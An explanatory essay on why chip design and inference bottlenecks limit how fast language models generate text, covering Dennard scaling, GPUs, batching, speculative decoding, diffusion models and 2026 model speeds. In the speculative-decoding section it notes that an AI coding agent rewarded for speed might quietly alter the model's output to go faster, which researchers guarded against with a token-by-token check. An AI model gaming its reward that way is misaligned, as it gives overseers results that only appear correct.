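A transistor conducts when its control voltage passes a threshold. If engineers lower the operating voltage but not the threshold, the transistor switches more slowly, so Dennard's rule lowers both together. But a transistor still leaks a little current below its threshold, and at room temperature this leakage grows about tenfold for every 60 to 100 millivolt reduction in the threshold. The silicon's temperature sets the 60-millivolt minimum, so shrinking the transistor doesn't lower it. After enough generations, chips were wasting a large share of their power on leakage through transistors that were switched off.

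Rambus, a chip company, reports a general consensus that Dennard scaling broke down between 2005 and 2007, because engineers could no longer lower the threshold and operating voltages. With the voltage fixed, the last factor in the product is 1 instead of 1/κ², and the heat per square millimetre doubles with every generation. If the clock rate is also held constant, the heat rises by a factor of only κ, or 40 per cent. A chip limited to the same power as its predecessor can therefore do only 1.4 times as much switching, although it has twice the transistors.

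Engineers mostly stopped raising clock speeds after 2004. Intel's fastest processors rose from 16 megahertz in 1985 to 3.8 gigahertz in 2004, but the fastest desktop processors of 2024 reached only about 6 gigahertz, in short bursts. If speeds had kept rising by Dennard's factor of 1.4 per generation for ten more generations, they would have reached about 110 gigahertz.

Transistor counts kept rising anyway. The Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026) argues that without Dennard's rule, a chip with ever more transistors would eventually melt, though this has not happened in the two decades since the rule failed. Engineers left parts of each chip idle at any given moment and let chips draw more power. Nvidia's A100 of 2020 draws up to 400 watts on 826 square millimetres of silicon, and its successor, the H100, draws up to 700 watts on 814. Under Dennard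 scaling the heat per square millimetre would have stayed the same, but it rose by nearly 80 per cent.

Manufacturers used the extra transistors to put more processor cores on each chip, first two, then four, then dozens. Each core could run its own sequence of instructions, but a program consisting of one long sequence gained nothing from the additional cores.

### What was left of the speed explosion

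A speed explosion requires each doubling of speed to take less than twice as much thinking as the last. The record of human engineers, who think at a constant speed, gives a rough value for this ratio, *r*. Before 2004, they doubled clock speed about every two and a half years. In the more than twenty years since, they have not doubled it again. For the next doubling, *r* is therefore at least 8, and higher after accounting for growth in the industry's research staff.

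Serial speed depends on how much a processor does in each clock tick as well as on how fast the clock runs. Designers found ways to do more per tick, and a program that uses a single core runs several times faster on a 2024 processor than on a 2004 one, but these gains came much more slowly than the earlier ones. After Dennard scaling failed, a fixed amount of design work no longer kept doubling the speed of a single chain of steps, as the argument had assumed it would. A machine designer might find a better switch than the silicon transistor, but the argument would then depend on an invention instead of a trend.

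Total computing power kept growing, so Solomonoff's version of the argument still stands, because it depends on having more artificial researchers rather than faster ones. The parallel penalty then determines how much a larger population of them speeds up progress.

### What a graphics chip does differently

Engineers design a central processor to finish one chain of instructions as quickly as possible. Much of its area goes to circuits that predict which instruction will come next, reorder instructions to avoid delays, and keep recent data close by. Graphics chips, or GPUs, were originally designed to compute the colours of millions of pixels, where the same calculation applies to every pixel and no pixel's result depends on another's. GPU designers therefore used most of the chip's area for arithmetic units and had one instruction control many of them.

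Nvidia's GPUs run threads (separate sequences of instructions) in groups of 32 that carry out the same instruction together. The A100 GPU has 108 multiprocessors, which are roughly equivalent to a central processor's cores. Each can hold 2,048 threads, so the whole chip can hold about 221,000. Nvidia's Vera central processor, sold alongside its 2026 GPUs, has 88 cores and runs 176 threads.

A GPU is designed to keep many threads running rather than to make any one thread fast. When a group of threads has to wait for data, the multiprocessor switches to another group, which keeps the chip busy. Chips and Cheese's *Nvidia's B200* measured this wait on a recent GPU and found that fetching a number from the nearest on-chip memory took 19.6 nanoseconds, or 39 clock cycles. A modern central processor typically needs four or five cycles. A program in which each number gives the location of the next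 would therefore run far more slowly on the GPU.

Most of a neural network's work is multiplying matrices, and each entry in the result can be calculated independently of the others. Multiplying two matrices with 4,096 rows and columns produces 16.8 million entries, each the sum of 4,096 products, and a chip with enough arithmetic units could work on all of them at once. Since 2017, Nvidia has also equipped chips with tensor cores, which only multiply small matrices. On the A100, they perform 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, compared with 78 trillion for the general-purpose units. A method that researchers can't express as matrix multiplication has to run on the general-purpose units, at a quarter of the tensor cores' speed.

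### AlexNet and the transformer

Most AI researchers took notice of GPUs in 2012, when Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton entered a neural network, later known as AlexNet, in a contest to recognise the objects in photographs. Its five best guesses missed the right answer 15.3 per cent of the time, compared with 26.2 per cent for the runner-up. The network applied mostly decades-old ideas on a new scale, with 60 million adjustable numbers and 1.2 million training images. Training took five to six days on two graphics cards made for video games. Neither card had enough memory for the whole network, so the researchers put half on each and let the halves exchange data only at certain layers. They expected faster GPUs and more images alone to improve their results.

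Photographs suited the hardware because a network can process all parts of an image at once. Text was harder because the leading language systems of the mid-2010s were recurrent networks, which read one word at a time and update an internal summary after each. The summary after word 500 depends on the summary after word 499, so a text of 1,000 words takes at least 1,000 steps in a row, however many arithmetic units the chip has.

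In 2017 Ashish Vaswani and seven colleagues, most of them at Google, removed this chain with a design called the transformer. Each position in a text is compared directly with the other positions through an operation called attention, and a layer handles all positions together. The number of successive steps therefore depends on the number of layers rather than the length of the text. The part of the original model that read the input had six layers. Attention requires more arithmetic. For a 1,000-word text, it makes about a million comparisons per layer, while a recurrent network makes 1,000 updates. The transformer is still better suited to a GPU, which can do many comparisons at once but has to do the recurrent updates one after another. Vaswani and colleagues trained their larger model in three and a half days on eight of Nvidia's P100 chips, and it translated English into German better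 than any earlier system.

A transformer can train on all the tokens in a text in parallel because the whole text already exists. It predicts the second token from the first, the third from the first two, and so on, all in one forward pass, as long as each position is prevented from seeing later tokens. A finished model still writes one token at a time, so generating text requires the sequential steps that the transformer removed from training.

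### Methods that fit the chips

Once chips improved mainly by doing more at once, each generation helped methods that could use the extra arithmetic but not those that needed a faster clock. In 2020 Sara Hooker, then at Google, called this "the hardware lottery", in which a research idea can win because it suits the available machines and not because it is the best idea. For the same cost, researchers could train a transformer on much more text than a recurrent network.

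Transformers were also easier to train on long texts. In recurrent networks the learning signal faded over many steps, while attention connects distant words directly. This makes it hard to say how much of the transformer's success was due to hardware. The recurrent designs that became competitive again in the 2020s, such as Mamba (2023), are fairly good evidence that hardware mattered a lot, because their update rules are simple enough for a GPU to compute a whole training text in parallel.

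Transformers are more limited than recurrent networks in sequential computation. Suppose five cups stand in a row and a text lists a thousand swaps between them. A recurrent network can keep track of the order and update it after each swap, however long the list is. A transformer that must answer at once has only its fixed number of layers. It can process a long list in few steps by combining swaps in pairs, then combining the pairs, and so on, but nobody knows a way to do this for lists of any length with a fixed number of layers and a reasonable number of units. Writing down intermediate results gets around the limit, but requires the transformer to produce more tokens one after another.

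Chip designers in turn adapted to the methods. The general-purpose units of the 2022 H100 perform 34 trillion operations a second on 64-bit numbers, which physicists and engineers need for simulations, according to Nvidia's datasheet. Those of the 2026 Rubin chip perform 33 trillion. Over the same period, the rate for 16-bit matrix multiplication quadrupled.

### Ten years of chips

Comparing chips across generations requires holding precision and sparsity constant. Precision matters because a chip can handle short numbers faster than long ones. Sparsity is a technique in which programmers force two of every four values to zero so that the chip can skip them. Nvidia's datasheet lists 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations a second for the H100 with sparsity, but Chu, Patel and Nishball (2026) report in *Vera Rubin* that hardly any programmers used it because it reduced accuracy. The dense rate,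 without skipping, is half as high. All rates in the table are peak dense rates for 16-bit numbers.

| Chip | Year | Transistors (billions) | Clock (GHz) | Arithmetic (trillion operations per second) | Memory bandwidth (TB per second) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P100 | 2016 | 15.3 | 1.48 | 21 | 0.73 |
| V100 | 2017 | 21.1 | 1.53 | 125 | 0.90 |
| A100 | 2020 | 54.2 | 1.41 | 312 | 1.56 |
| H100 | 2022 | 80 | 1.98 | 990 | 3.35 |
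| Blackwell (GB200) | 2024 | 208 | 1.90 | 2,500 | 8 |
| Rubin | 2026 | 336 | 2.38 | 4,000 | 19.2 |
| **Growth factor** | | **22** | **1.6** | **190** | **26** |

Most of the figures come from Nvidia. The H100's clock rate comes from AnandTech's *NVIDIA Blackwell Architecture and B200/B100 Accelerators Announced*, the Blackwell and Rubin clock rates from Chu and colleagues, and Blackwell's arithmetic rate and bandwidth from their firm, SemiAnalysis. Rubin's bandwidth is the least settled figure. In July 2026 Nvidia described it as "up to 22 TB/s", but the company's product page lists 19.2 TB/s. Chu and colleagues had reported in February that memory suppliers were struggling to reach 22 TB/s.

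At these rates, the clock speed doubles about every fifteen years and the arithmetic rate about every sixteen months. The P100 performed about 14,000 operations per clock tick, and Rubin performs about 1.7 million. Part of this growth was a one-time gain from tensor cores, which the V100 was the first of these chips to include. The arithmetic rate rose sixfold in the year between the P100 and the V100, while the clock speed barely changed. From the V100 onwards, the arithmetic rate grew 32-fold and bandwidth 21-fold. Blackwell and Rubin are each made of two large pieces of silicon that software treats as one chip, so the growth per piece is half the growth shown in the table. Rubin draws up to 2,300 watts.

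Nvidia advertises 50,000 trillion operations a second for Rubin, which would make the growth since 2016 about 2,400-fold instead of 190-fold. That figure applies to 4-bit numbers and holds only if the chip can skip many zeros. But SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA B200* reports that developers of leading open models now release them in 4-bit form with almost no loss of accuracy compared with 8 bits, so the useful gain in arithmetic for running such models is well above 190-fold.

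The time a chip waits for its main memory has not improved with this growth. Chips and Cheese found the wait slightly longer on Blackwell than on the H100 or the A100, and Ibarra, Shan and Nishball (2026), in *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72*, think Rubin is unlikely to improve on Blackwell.

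## What limits how fast a language model can generate text?

Before answering a question, a language model processes the whole prompt. Every token of the prompt already exists, so the chips can process them all together, as they do with text during training. For each token, every layer computes two sets of numbers called keys and values. The chips store these in memory, in the key-value cache, so that later tokens can use them without computing them again.

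A language model writes its answer one token at a time. Each forward pass produces a probability for every token in the model's vocabulary, which typically contains 50,000 to 250,000 tokens. A program draws one token according to those probabilities and appends it to the text. The next pass starts from the lengthened text, so an answer of 1,000 tokens takes 1,000 passes in a row. Adding chips can change how long each pass takes, but not how many passes are needed.

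### Why the arithmetic units wait

A chip spends most of each pass reading the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A large model has billions of weights, but the fast memory next to the chip's arithmetic units holds only tens of megabytes. The weights therefore sit in the chip's main memory, and the chip has to read them all again for every token. *LLM inference speed of light* (2024) explains that the chip then does only one multiplication and one addition with each weight.

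In 2022 the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt worked through an example in which a list of 4,096 numbers representing one token passes through 16 matrices in turn, each with 4,096 rows and columns. At two bytes per number, the matrices take up about 0.5 gigabytes. An A100 chip reads 1.5 terabytes a second from memory, so reading them takes about 330 microseconds. The chip can do the arithmetic, about half a billion operations, in 1.6 microseconds, so its arithmetic units are idle for 99.5 per cent of the pass.

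Measured speeds are close to the limit set by reading the weights from memory. Generating each token with Mistral 7B, a small open model, requires reading 14.2 gigabytes of weights. A gaming card that reads about one terabyte a second needs at least 14.1 milliseconds to do this, and the program described in *LLM inference speed of light* took 15.4. Storing each weight in 8 bits instead of 16 cut the minimum to 7.0 milliseconds and the measured time to 7.8. Halving the number of bytes almost doubled the speed, although the number of multiplications stayed the same.

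A chip can keep its arithmetic units busier by serving many users at once. If 256 users each need a token at the same moment, the chip can read each weight once and use it for all of them. In Steinhardt's example, memory traffic then takes about 350 microseconds and arithmetic about 400. Because the two overlap, the pass takes 400 microseconds, compared with 330 for a single user. Each user waits about a fifth longer per token, but the chip's throughput rises from about 3,000 tokens a second to 640,000.

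Batching is the main reason a language model's throughput is so much higher than its serial speed. Giving a whole chip to one user would save that user 70 microseconds per token but cut the chip's total output by more than 99 per cent.

Batching doesn't help with the key-value cache, because each user's text is different. This hardly matters for short texts, but for long ones the cache can be larger than the model itself. *LLM inference speed of light* gives the example of Command-R, a 2024 model with 35 billion weights, compressed to about 4.5 bits each. With a text of 100,000 tokens, a pass for one user reads about 20 gigabytes of weights and 65 gigabytes of keys and values. Many models make the cache several times smaller by letting groups of calculations share the same keys and values. *Inference Economics of Language Models* (Erdil, 2025) estimates that even with short texts, chips working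 at practical speeds use only a third to a fifth as much of their arithmetic capacity when writing an answer as when reading the prompt.

### Exchanging copies for speed

One chip needs at least 330 microseconds for Steinhardt's example, but several chips can split each matrix between them. Four chips could each hold a quarter of every matrix and read their quarters at the same time. Steinhardt found that this cut the time per layer from 25 microseconds to about 6 with 256 requests in the batch.

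How far can the splitting go? Let each chip hold a block of a matrix with *m* rows and *m* columns, and let *b* requests share the pass. For that block the chip performs 2*m*²*b* operations. It moves 2*m*² bytes of weights and 4*mb* bytes of inputs and outputs. If *C* is the chip's arithmetic rate and *M* its memory bandwidth, then

time = the larger of 2*m*²*b* / *C* and (2*m*² + 4*mb*) / *M*

The two quantities are equal when *m* and *b* are both 3*C*/*M*, which is about 470 on a later A100 with 2 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth. At that size, the chip's memory bandwidth and arithmetic units are both fully used, and one multiplication takes 54*C*²/*M*³ seconds.

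If both *m* and *b* shrink by a factor of *k*, the arithmetic on each chip falls by *k*³, because it is proportional to rows times columns times requests. The amount of data falls only by *k*², because each table of numbers has two dimensions. Memory is now slower than arithmetic, so the pass becomes *k*² times faster and the arithmetic units are busy for only 1/*k* of the time.

Smaller blocks spread the same model over *k*² times as many chips, and the batch on those chips is *k* times smaller. At the ordinary speed, the same chips could serve *k*² full batches, which is *k*³ times as many requests. An operator can therefore trade *k*³ copies of a model running at the ordinary speed for one copy running *k*² times as fast. With *k* = 2, eight copies become one copy at four times the speed, and total output halves. With *k* = 5, 125 copies become one at 25 times the speed.

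If this tradeoff held, an AI company could increase a model's serial speed whenever it wanted, with a moderate loss of throughput. In *What will GPT 2030 look like*, a 2023 forecast, Steinhardt expected a typical model of 2030 to write five times as fast as a person thinks, and noted that its owner could raise this to 125 times by cutting throughput to a fifth. Steinhardt thought the method could in theory speed up a model at least 100-fold, and that operators had not widely adopted it because nobody yet needed the speed.

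Steinhardt also estimated how long a pass would take on a large cluster of A100s. Each multiplication would take about a microsecond if the hardware were fully used, or 4 to 5 microseconds after allowing for imperfect efficiency and about 1.5 microseconds of delay. Chinchilla, a 2022 Google DeepMind model, needs 160 multiplications in a row, so a pass would take about 0.7 milliseconds. That gives about 1,400 tokens a second, roughly 170 times the usual estimate of human thinking speed, 380 words a minute. Reaching that speed would require between 500 and 2,000 chips working on the same text.

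Steinhardt's figure is much higher than the earlier estimate of 50 tokens a second because that estimate assumed 200 multiplications of 100 microseconds each. Both figures describe the same chip, but they assume the operator is willing to waste different amounts of its capacity.

The formula also explains why better chips did little to improve this kind of speed for several years. A chip with more arithmetic units needs larger blocks to keep them busy, and larger blocks take longer to read. For the V100, the first A100 and the H100, the ideal time per multiplication is 1.2, 1.4 and 1.4 microseconds, although arithmetic rates rose eightfold. With Blackwell and Rubin, memory bandwidth grew faster relative to arithmetic, and the ideal time drops to 0.7 and then 0.12 microseconds, at which point the calculation itself no longer limits speed.

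### The delay that more chips make worse

If companies could buy speed on these terms, they could serve models far faster than they do. Ege Erdil of Epoch AI, an organisation that researches trends in AI, set out to explain why they don't.

When chips split a matrix between them, each computes only part of every sum. They must add these parts together and share the totals before any of them can start the next multiplication. Starting this exchange takes much longer than sending the numbers, because there are few numbers to send. Epoch AI's *Inference economics of language models*, a summary of Erdil's work, gives a delay of 30 microseconds for one standard method on a machine with eight H100s, even if the chips are combining a single byte.

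A typical layer needs four such exchanges, so a model with 80 layers needs 320 per token. At 30 microseconds each, they take 9.6 milliseconds, which limits the model to about 100 tokens a second however many chips it uses. Steinhardt had said that trading copies for speed would stop working once delays dominated, but he assumed delays of one or two microseconds and did not include their growth in his analysis.

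They do grow. Erdil's simplest model arranges the *N* chips in a square grid, so that each sum runs along a side of √*N* chips, and charges one microsecond for each hop from chip to chip. The time for a pass is

time = *E* × 2(√*N* − 1) + *W* / *N*

Here *W* is the time a single chip would need to read all the weights, and *E* is the number of exchanges multiplied by the delay per hop. More chips make the second part shorter and the first part longer. For Llama 3 70B, an open model with 80 layers and about 141 gigabytes of weights, running on H100s, *W* is 43 milliseconds and *E* is 0.32 milliseconds. The formula then gives these times:

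| Chips | Reading weights (ms) | Exchanging results (ms) | Whole pass (ms) | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43 | 0 | 43 | 23 |
| 8 | 5.3 | 1.2 | 6.5 | 153 |
| 26 | 1.6 | 2.6 | 4.3 | 234 |
| 100 | 0.4 | 5.8 | 6.2 | 162 |

The model runs fastest on 26 chips, and adding more slows it down, so an operator would have reason to stop there even if cost didn't matter. In practice, a single H100 couldn't hold the model, and with a hundred chips engineers would choose a layout with fewer hops.

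With the best number of chips, a pass takes roughly 3 × *E*^(2/3) × *W*^(1/3). Speed therefore rises only with the cube root of memory bandwidth. Doubling the bandwidth shortens the pass by about 20 per cent, while halving the delay per hop shortens it by 37 per cent. Adding layers slows a model more than widening them does, because engineers can spread a wide layer over more chips but must run the layers one after another. Designers usually increase the number of layers in proportion to the fourth root of the number of weights. Under the formula, this makes speed inversely proportional to the square root of model size, so a model four times as large generates text half as fast.

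The predictions fit measured speeds well for such a crude model. Google had measured best times of 4, 13 and 32 milliseconds per token for versions of its PaLM model with 8, 62 and 540 billion weights. Starting from the smallest version's time, the square-root rule predicts 11 and 33 milliseconds for the other two. Chips from Groq, which specialises in fast text generation, have about 24 times the memory bandwidth of an H100. The cube-root rule predicts that they generate text nearly three times as fast, and Erdil found that they were two to three times as fast.

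Erdil's full model includes the time to start each exchange (6.8 microseconds with a faster method) and each calculation (about 4 microseconds). Each token requires 320 of each, so these delays alone total about 3.5 milliseconds, five times Steinhardt's estimate for an entire pass. The full model gives maximum speeds of 189 tokens a second for Llama 3 70B and 122 for a version with 405 billion weights. Erdil calculates that 107 and 61 tokens a second, respectively, are the best value for typical customers. Paying for the maximum speed therefore makes a language model at most about twice as fast, far less than 25 or 100 times.

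### How much faster the same chips could go

Erdil's maximum depends on delays that engineers can reduce. A more optimistic analysis, *LIMINAL* (2025), by Michael Davies, Karu Sankaralingam and colleagues, uses much the same inputs: the number of chips, their arithmetic rate and bandwidth, the delay of each exchange, and what each layer of the model requires. Its predictions for existing hardware were off by 7.6 per cent on average. The paper then applies the same method to systems that engineers could build with current or near-future parts.

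In a talk on this work, Sankaralingam, in *Serving Intelligence*, estimated that well-tuned systems of 128 chips can give each user 2,000 to 5,000 tokens a second, or about 240 to 600 times the usual figure for human thinking. Some large models fall short of that range:

| Model | Erdil's maximum (tokens per second) | Sankaralingam, 8 chips | Sankaralingam, 128 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 189, on 24 chips | 381 | 2,100 |
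| Llama 3 405B | 122, on 48 chips | 80 | 780 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 215, on 14 chips | 522 | 2,400 |

The gap between the two estimates is wider than it looks, since Erdil's figures already assume that a small model drafts text for the large one to check. Most of the gap seems to come from the delays each assumes. At 2,100 tokens a second, a pass through Llama 3 70B takes less than half a millisecond, or about 6 microseconds for each of its 80 layers. Erdil allows more than that just to start one of the four exchanges in a layer. Neither estimate is obviously wrong, because Erdil describes machines running Nvidia's standard communication software, while Sankaralingam, who works at Nvidia, describes what careful engineering might achieve. The paper itself is somewhat more cautious than the talk and gives a range of 1,000 to 2,500 tokens a second for leading models on current and soon-to-appear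 technology.

Even in the optimistic version, speed grows much more slowly than the number of chips working on each token. Using 16 times as many chips makes Llama 3 70B 5.5 times as fast, but it makes gpt-oss-120b only 1.6 times as fast, raising its speed from 3,200 tokens a second to 5,000. The gpt-oss-120b model is a mixture of experts, so it divides many of its weights into groups and uses only a few groups for each token. The chips read only about 5 billion of its 116 billion weights per token. That leaves little reading to divide among them, so the delays become the main limit on speed at a smaller number of chips.

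*LIMINAL* finds that doubling or quadrupling the memory bandwidth of the H100 generation gives large gains in speed, with diminishing gains after that. At ten times the bandwidth, the delay in synchronising the chips becomes a decisive factor, and cutting it below 2.5 microseconds increases speed substantially. Arithmetic is hardly ever the limit. With few users, the tensor cores, which do most of the arithmetic, are busy 1 per cent of the time or less. *LIMINAL* concludes that going beyond 10,000 tokens a second will take new algorithms as well as better hardware.

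It also shows that operators gain little by pursuing the last bit of speed. On a large system, slowing Llama 3 70B from 2,059 tokens a second per user to 1,913 allows a bigger batch and raises total output per watt nearly thirtyfold.

### Letting a small model guess

The time in each pass goes to reading weights, so a pass that processed several tokens of the same answer would take hardly longer than a pass for one. The later tokens don't exist yet, so in speculative decoding, which is now widespread, a small, fast model guesses them.

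The small model drafts perhaps five tokens, one after another. The large model then reads the whole draft in a single pass, as it would read a prompt, and calculates the probability it would have given to each token. The program keeps any token to which the large model gives at least as much probability as the small one did. It keeps any other token with a probability equal to the large model's probability divided by the small model's. At the first rejection, the program replaces the rejected token with one drawn from a corrected distribution and discards the rest of the draft. The correction makes the final text follow exactly the same probabilities as if the large model had written every token itself, so the method doesn't reduce quality.

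If each drafted token has the same chance *a* of surviving and the draft is *g* tokens long, a pass of the large model yields on average

(1 − *a*^*g*) / (1 − *a*)

tokens. Erdil found acceptance rates between 0.7 and 0.9 for models of the Llama family. At 0.8, a draft of five tokens yields 3.4 and a draft of eight yields 4.2. Even an endless draft would yield only five, because sooner or later the small model makes a bad guess. After subtracting the time for drafting, Erdil estimated that the method makes Llama 3 70B 66 per cent faster and doubles the speed of the 405-billion version at the same cost per token.

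Later systems have done better. *Speculative Speculative Decoding* (2026) reports nearly five times the speed of one-token-at-a-time generation on a Llama model with 70 billion weights, about 30 per cent faster than the strongest earlier systems. *SpecPilot* (Li, Chai and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest gain. It builds on recent systems in which the small model drafts a block of 8 or 16 tokens in one pass. As published, those systems generated text 4.46 times as fast as the large model alone. Li and colleagues used AI coding agents to improve them for each combination of model and chip, which raised the speedup to 10.87 times.

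The agents found a way to store 16-bit weights in about 12 bits without losing any information, which reduces how much data the chip must read. They also had the large model check a branching tree of alternative drafts instead of a single chain, so that if one guess failed, another could take its place. Checking more tokens added almost no time. On an H100, the multiplications in a pass took 17.88 milliseconds for one token and 18.58 for 64. Because an agent rewarded for speed may quietly change the model's output to make it faster, a separate program compared every token with the original system's. The agents more than doubled the writing speed of other AI systems on the same chips by improving only the software. Yudkowsky had guessed in 2013 that the gains would come mainly from software.

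These figures are for one user at a time. With many users, batching already uses the arithmetic units that speculative decoding relies on being idle, so checking wrong guesses takes capacity from other requests. *SPEED-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for speculative decoding systems, was designed partly to measure this effect. In *Speculative Decoding* (2026), an evaluation of several methods, one sped up a small Llama model by 73 per cent for a single request but by only 21 per cent with 128 requests in the batch. Li and colleagues' speedup also falls, from 10.87 times to 3.93.

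### Writing many tokens at once

Diffusion language models can generate several tokens at once and in any order, instead of one at a time from left to right. The idea comes from image generators, which start with random noise and remove a little of it at each step. *How To Build A Modern Diffusion Language Model* (Kuleshov, Arriola and colleagues, 2026) describes the simplest version for text. During training, a program hides a random share of the tokens in a passage, and the model learns to fill them in. To generate text, the model starts with every token hidden and predicts them all at once. The program keeps a few predictions, usually those with the highest confidence, and runs the model again on the partly filled passage, repeating this until no tokens are hidden.

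The number of passes then depends on how many rounds of refinement the passage needs, not on its length. The passes must still run one after another. Most practical systems also generate a long answer in blocks, finishing each one before starting the next.

This method can produce errors because the model chooses each token in a round without taking into account the others chosen in that round. Where either "she sells" or "they sell" would be fine, it may write "she sell". More rounds give the model more chances to avoid or repair such errors, but each round takes time. *UNIFUSION* (2026) measured the effect on speed with a very small model, the size of the smallest GPT-2, writing passages of 512 tokens. The model was 17 times as fast as the ordinary GPT-2 with 16 rounds and four times as fast with 64. With 256 rounds, or two tokens per round, it was hardly any faster.

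Google DeepMind's *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026) gives the fullest comparison at a useful size. The team retrained Gemma 4, an open model with 25 billion weights that uses about 4 billion of them per token, as a diffusion model that writes blocks of 256 tokens. A block takes about 12 rounds on average, plus a pass to store the finished text. Each round takes 3.2 times as long as an ordinary pass, mainly because a block of 256 tokens uses about 84 of the 128 groups of weights in each layer, while a single token uses 8. But each pass yields nearly 20 tokens on average. On one H100 serving one user, the diffusion model wrote 1,479 tokens a second, compared with 204 for the original model, or 303 with speculative decoding.

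The retrained model's lead is larger when measured by time per answer, because it also writes shorter answers. Across seven sets of test questions, it averaged 4,001 tokens per answer, compared with 7,207 for the original. At the speeds above, the retrained model would take 2.7 seconds per answer and the original 24.

The diffusion model's answers were also worse than the original's. It scored 69 per cent on problems from a 2026 mathematics competition, where the original scored 88, and 73 on graduate-level science questions, where the original scored 82. The two scored almost the same on simple arithmetic problems. Diffusion may not be the only cause of the lower scores. The team converted an existing model because that was cheap, and says this choice reduced quality somewhat. Mercury 2, a commercial diffusion model from the company Inception, scored 92 on the same competition problems while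 writing about 600 tokens a second. Its size is not public, so its score doesn't show how much diffusion lowers quality in a model of a given size.

This advantage also disappears when many users share the chip. At about 32 users, the original model begins to produce more text in total than the diffusion model. Google DeepMind had not yet tuned the software for large batches, so the crossover may move, but its cause will remain. Diffusion does more arithmetic per token, which adds no time only while the arithmetic units would otherwise be idle.

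The diffusion model is slower than the model it came from by one measure of serial speed, the number of passes completed per second. Each pass takes 13.56 milliseconds, so it completes about 74 a second, while the original completes 204. It still generates more tokens per second because each pass produces more of them. Speculative decoding has a similar limit, since it saves time only on tokens that a smaller model can predict, though these make up most of routine prose and code. When each step in a chain of reasoning depends on the result of the last, neither method can skip the steps that are hard to guess.

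## How fast do models run now, and what does more speed cost?

Jacob Steinhardt's June 2023 forecast is useful for comparison because it gave numbers and a date for the speed of future models. It described "GPT2030", the kind of language model Steinhardt expected in 2030, and started from measurements his collaborator Lev McKinney made in early April 2023. McKinney asked several models to count upwards from 1 and timed how long each took to write a set number of tokens. OpenAI's GPT-4 wrote 493 tokens a minute and GPT-3.5 wrote 1,641. The usual estimate for human thought is 500 tokens a minute, so GPT-4 ran at about human speed. By the time Steinhardt published the forecast, GPT-4 had reached about 12 tokens a second (720 a minute), or 1.4 times human speed.

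Steinhardt's median forecast for 2030 was five times human speed. He gave even odds that the true figure would fall between half and 20 times human speed, and thought this range was probably too narrow. Larger models run more slowly, and in one family of open models that McKinney timed, a tenfold increase in size cut the speed to about a quarter. Better chips and software make models faster, and Steinhardt couldn't tell which effect would be larger. He settled on five because he expected companies to want models that write faster than people read, but saw diminishing practical benefits beyond that speed.

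Human thought is equivalent to 8.3 tokens per second. The median forecast for AI was equivalent to 42 tokens per second, and the top of the forecast range to 167. An owner willing to give up throughput could run a model at 125 times human speed, or about 1,040 tokens per second, at five times the cost.

The forecast also covered throughput. A company that has just trained a model still has the chips it used, and can run copies of the model on them. Training takes about three times as much arithmetic per token as writing does. The computation that trained GPT-3 on roughly 300 billion tokens could therefore have written about 900 billion, which is 3,400 years of thought at 500 tokens a minute. For 2030 Steinhardt expected a training run some 33,000 times as large as GPT-3's, enough for 1.8 million years of human-speed work, with a range from 400,000 to 10 million. At five times human speed,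 the copies would finish that work in 2.4 months. A fifth as many copies at 125 times human speed would do 360,000 years of it in three days. (These years have no nights or weekends. People who work 2,000 hours a year would need a workforce of about 39 million to do 1.8 million such years in 2.4 months.)

### Speeds in late 2026

Leading models passed Steinhardt's median about four years early. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 tops the ranking of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests commercial models. At its highest effort setting, where it thinks most before answering, it writes 103 tokens a second, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*. That is 12 times the usual figure for the speed of human thought.

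OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra ranks second in the Intelligence Index. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives its price but not its speed, so the speeds here are for its predecessor. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* lists 45 to 49 tokens a second, depending on the effort setting, while another Artificial Analysis reading was 71. For Gemini 4, the programmer Simon Willison described on his weblog a Google slide that rates each model's speed with up to five rocket icons. Carbon, meant for the hardest projects, gets two, Neon gets three and a half, and the cheaper and less capable Hydrogen gets five.

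The table compares flagship models with human thought at 8.3 tokens a second.

| Model | Released | Tokens per second | Speed-up factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 8.2 | 1 |
| Claude 2.1 | 2023 | 14 | 1.6 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 2024 | 27 | 3.3 |
| GPT-5.2, without reasoning | 2025 | 64 | 7.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2026 | 109 | 13 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2026 | 53 | 6.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2026 | 78 | 9.4 |
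| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | 45 to 71 | 5.4 to 8.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 2026 | 62 | 7.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 2026 | 103 | 12 |

The GPT-4 figure comes from McKinney. WhatLLM's *Compare LLM models across providers* gives the figures for the two oldest Claude models, Dataconomy's *GPT-5.2 (Non-reasoning)* gives the one for GPT-5.2, and Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1* gives the one for Fable 5.1. The rest come from three news articles: *Gemini Takes the Lead* for Gemini 3.1 Pro, *Claude Debuts Another Opus* for Opus 5, and *DeepSeek V4 Pro Gets Refreshed* for DeepSeek's model.

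From GPT-4 in April 2023 to Fable 5.2 in November 2026, speed rose about 12-fold, doubling roughly once a year. The rise was uneven. GPT-6 Astra appeared nine months after GPT-5.2 but may be no faster. Companies probably used part of the gain from better chips to run larger models, as Steinhardt thought they might, but outsiders can't check this because OpenAI has not disclosed GPT-6 Astra's size.

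Individual published speeds are also rough, and seem accurate only to within a factor of one and a half or two. WhatLLM lists Claude 2.1 at 14 tokens a second on Anthropic's own service and 30 on Amazon's. Anthropic said Fable 5.2 writes up to 30 per cent faster than Fable 5.1, which would raise the speed from 62 tokens a second to at most 81, but Fable 5.2's measured speed is 103. The number of users on the servers, the effort setting and the day of the test could all explain such gaps.

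Even so, every 2026 model in the table is above Steinhardt's median of 42 and below the 167 at the top of his range. Uncertainty about how fast people think matters more. If a person thinks at 4,200 words a minute, the figure based on expanded inner speech, Fable 5.2 is only about as fast as a person. Steinhardt also suspected that the usual conversion of four tokens to three words overstates the models' speed, and that two tokens per word might be more accurate. At that rate, Fable 5.2 is 8 times as fast as a person thinking at 380 words a minute, rather than 12 times.

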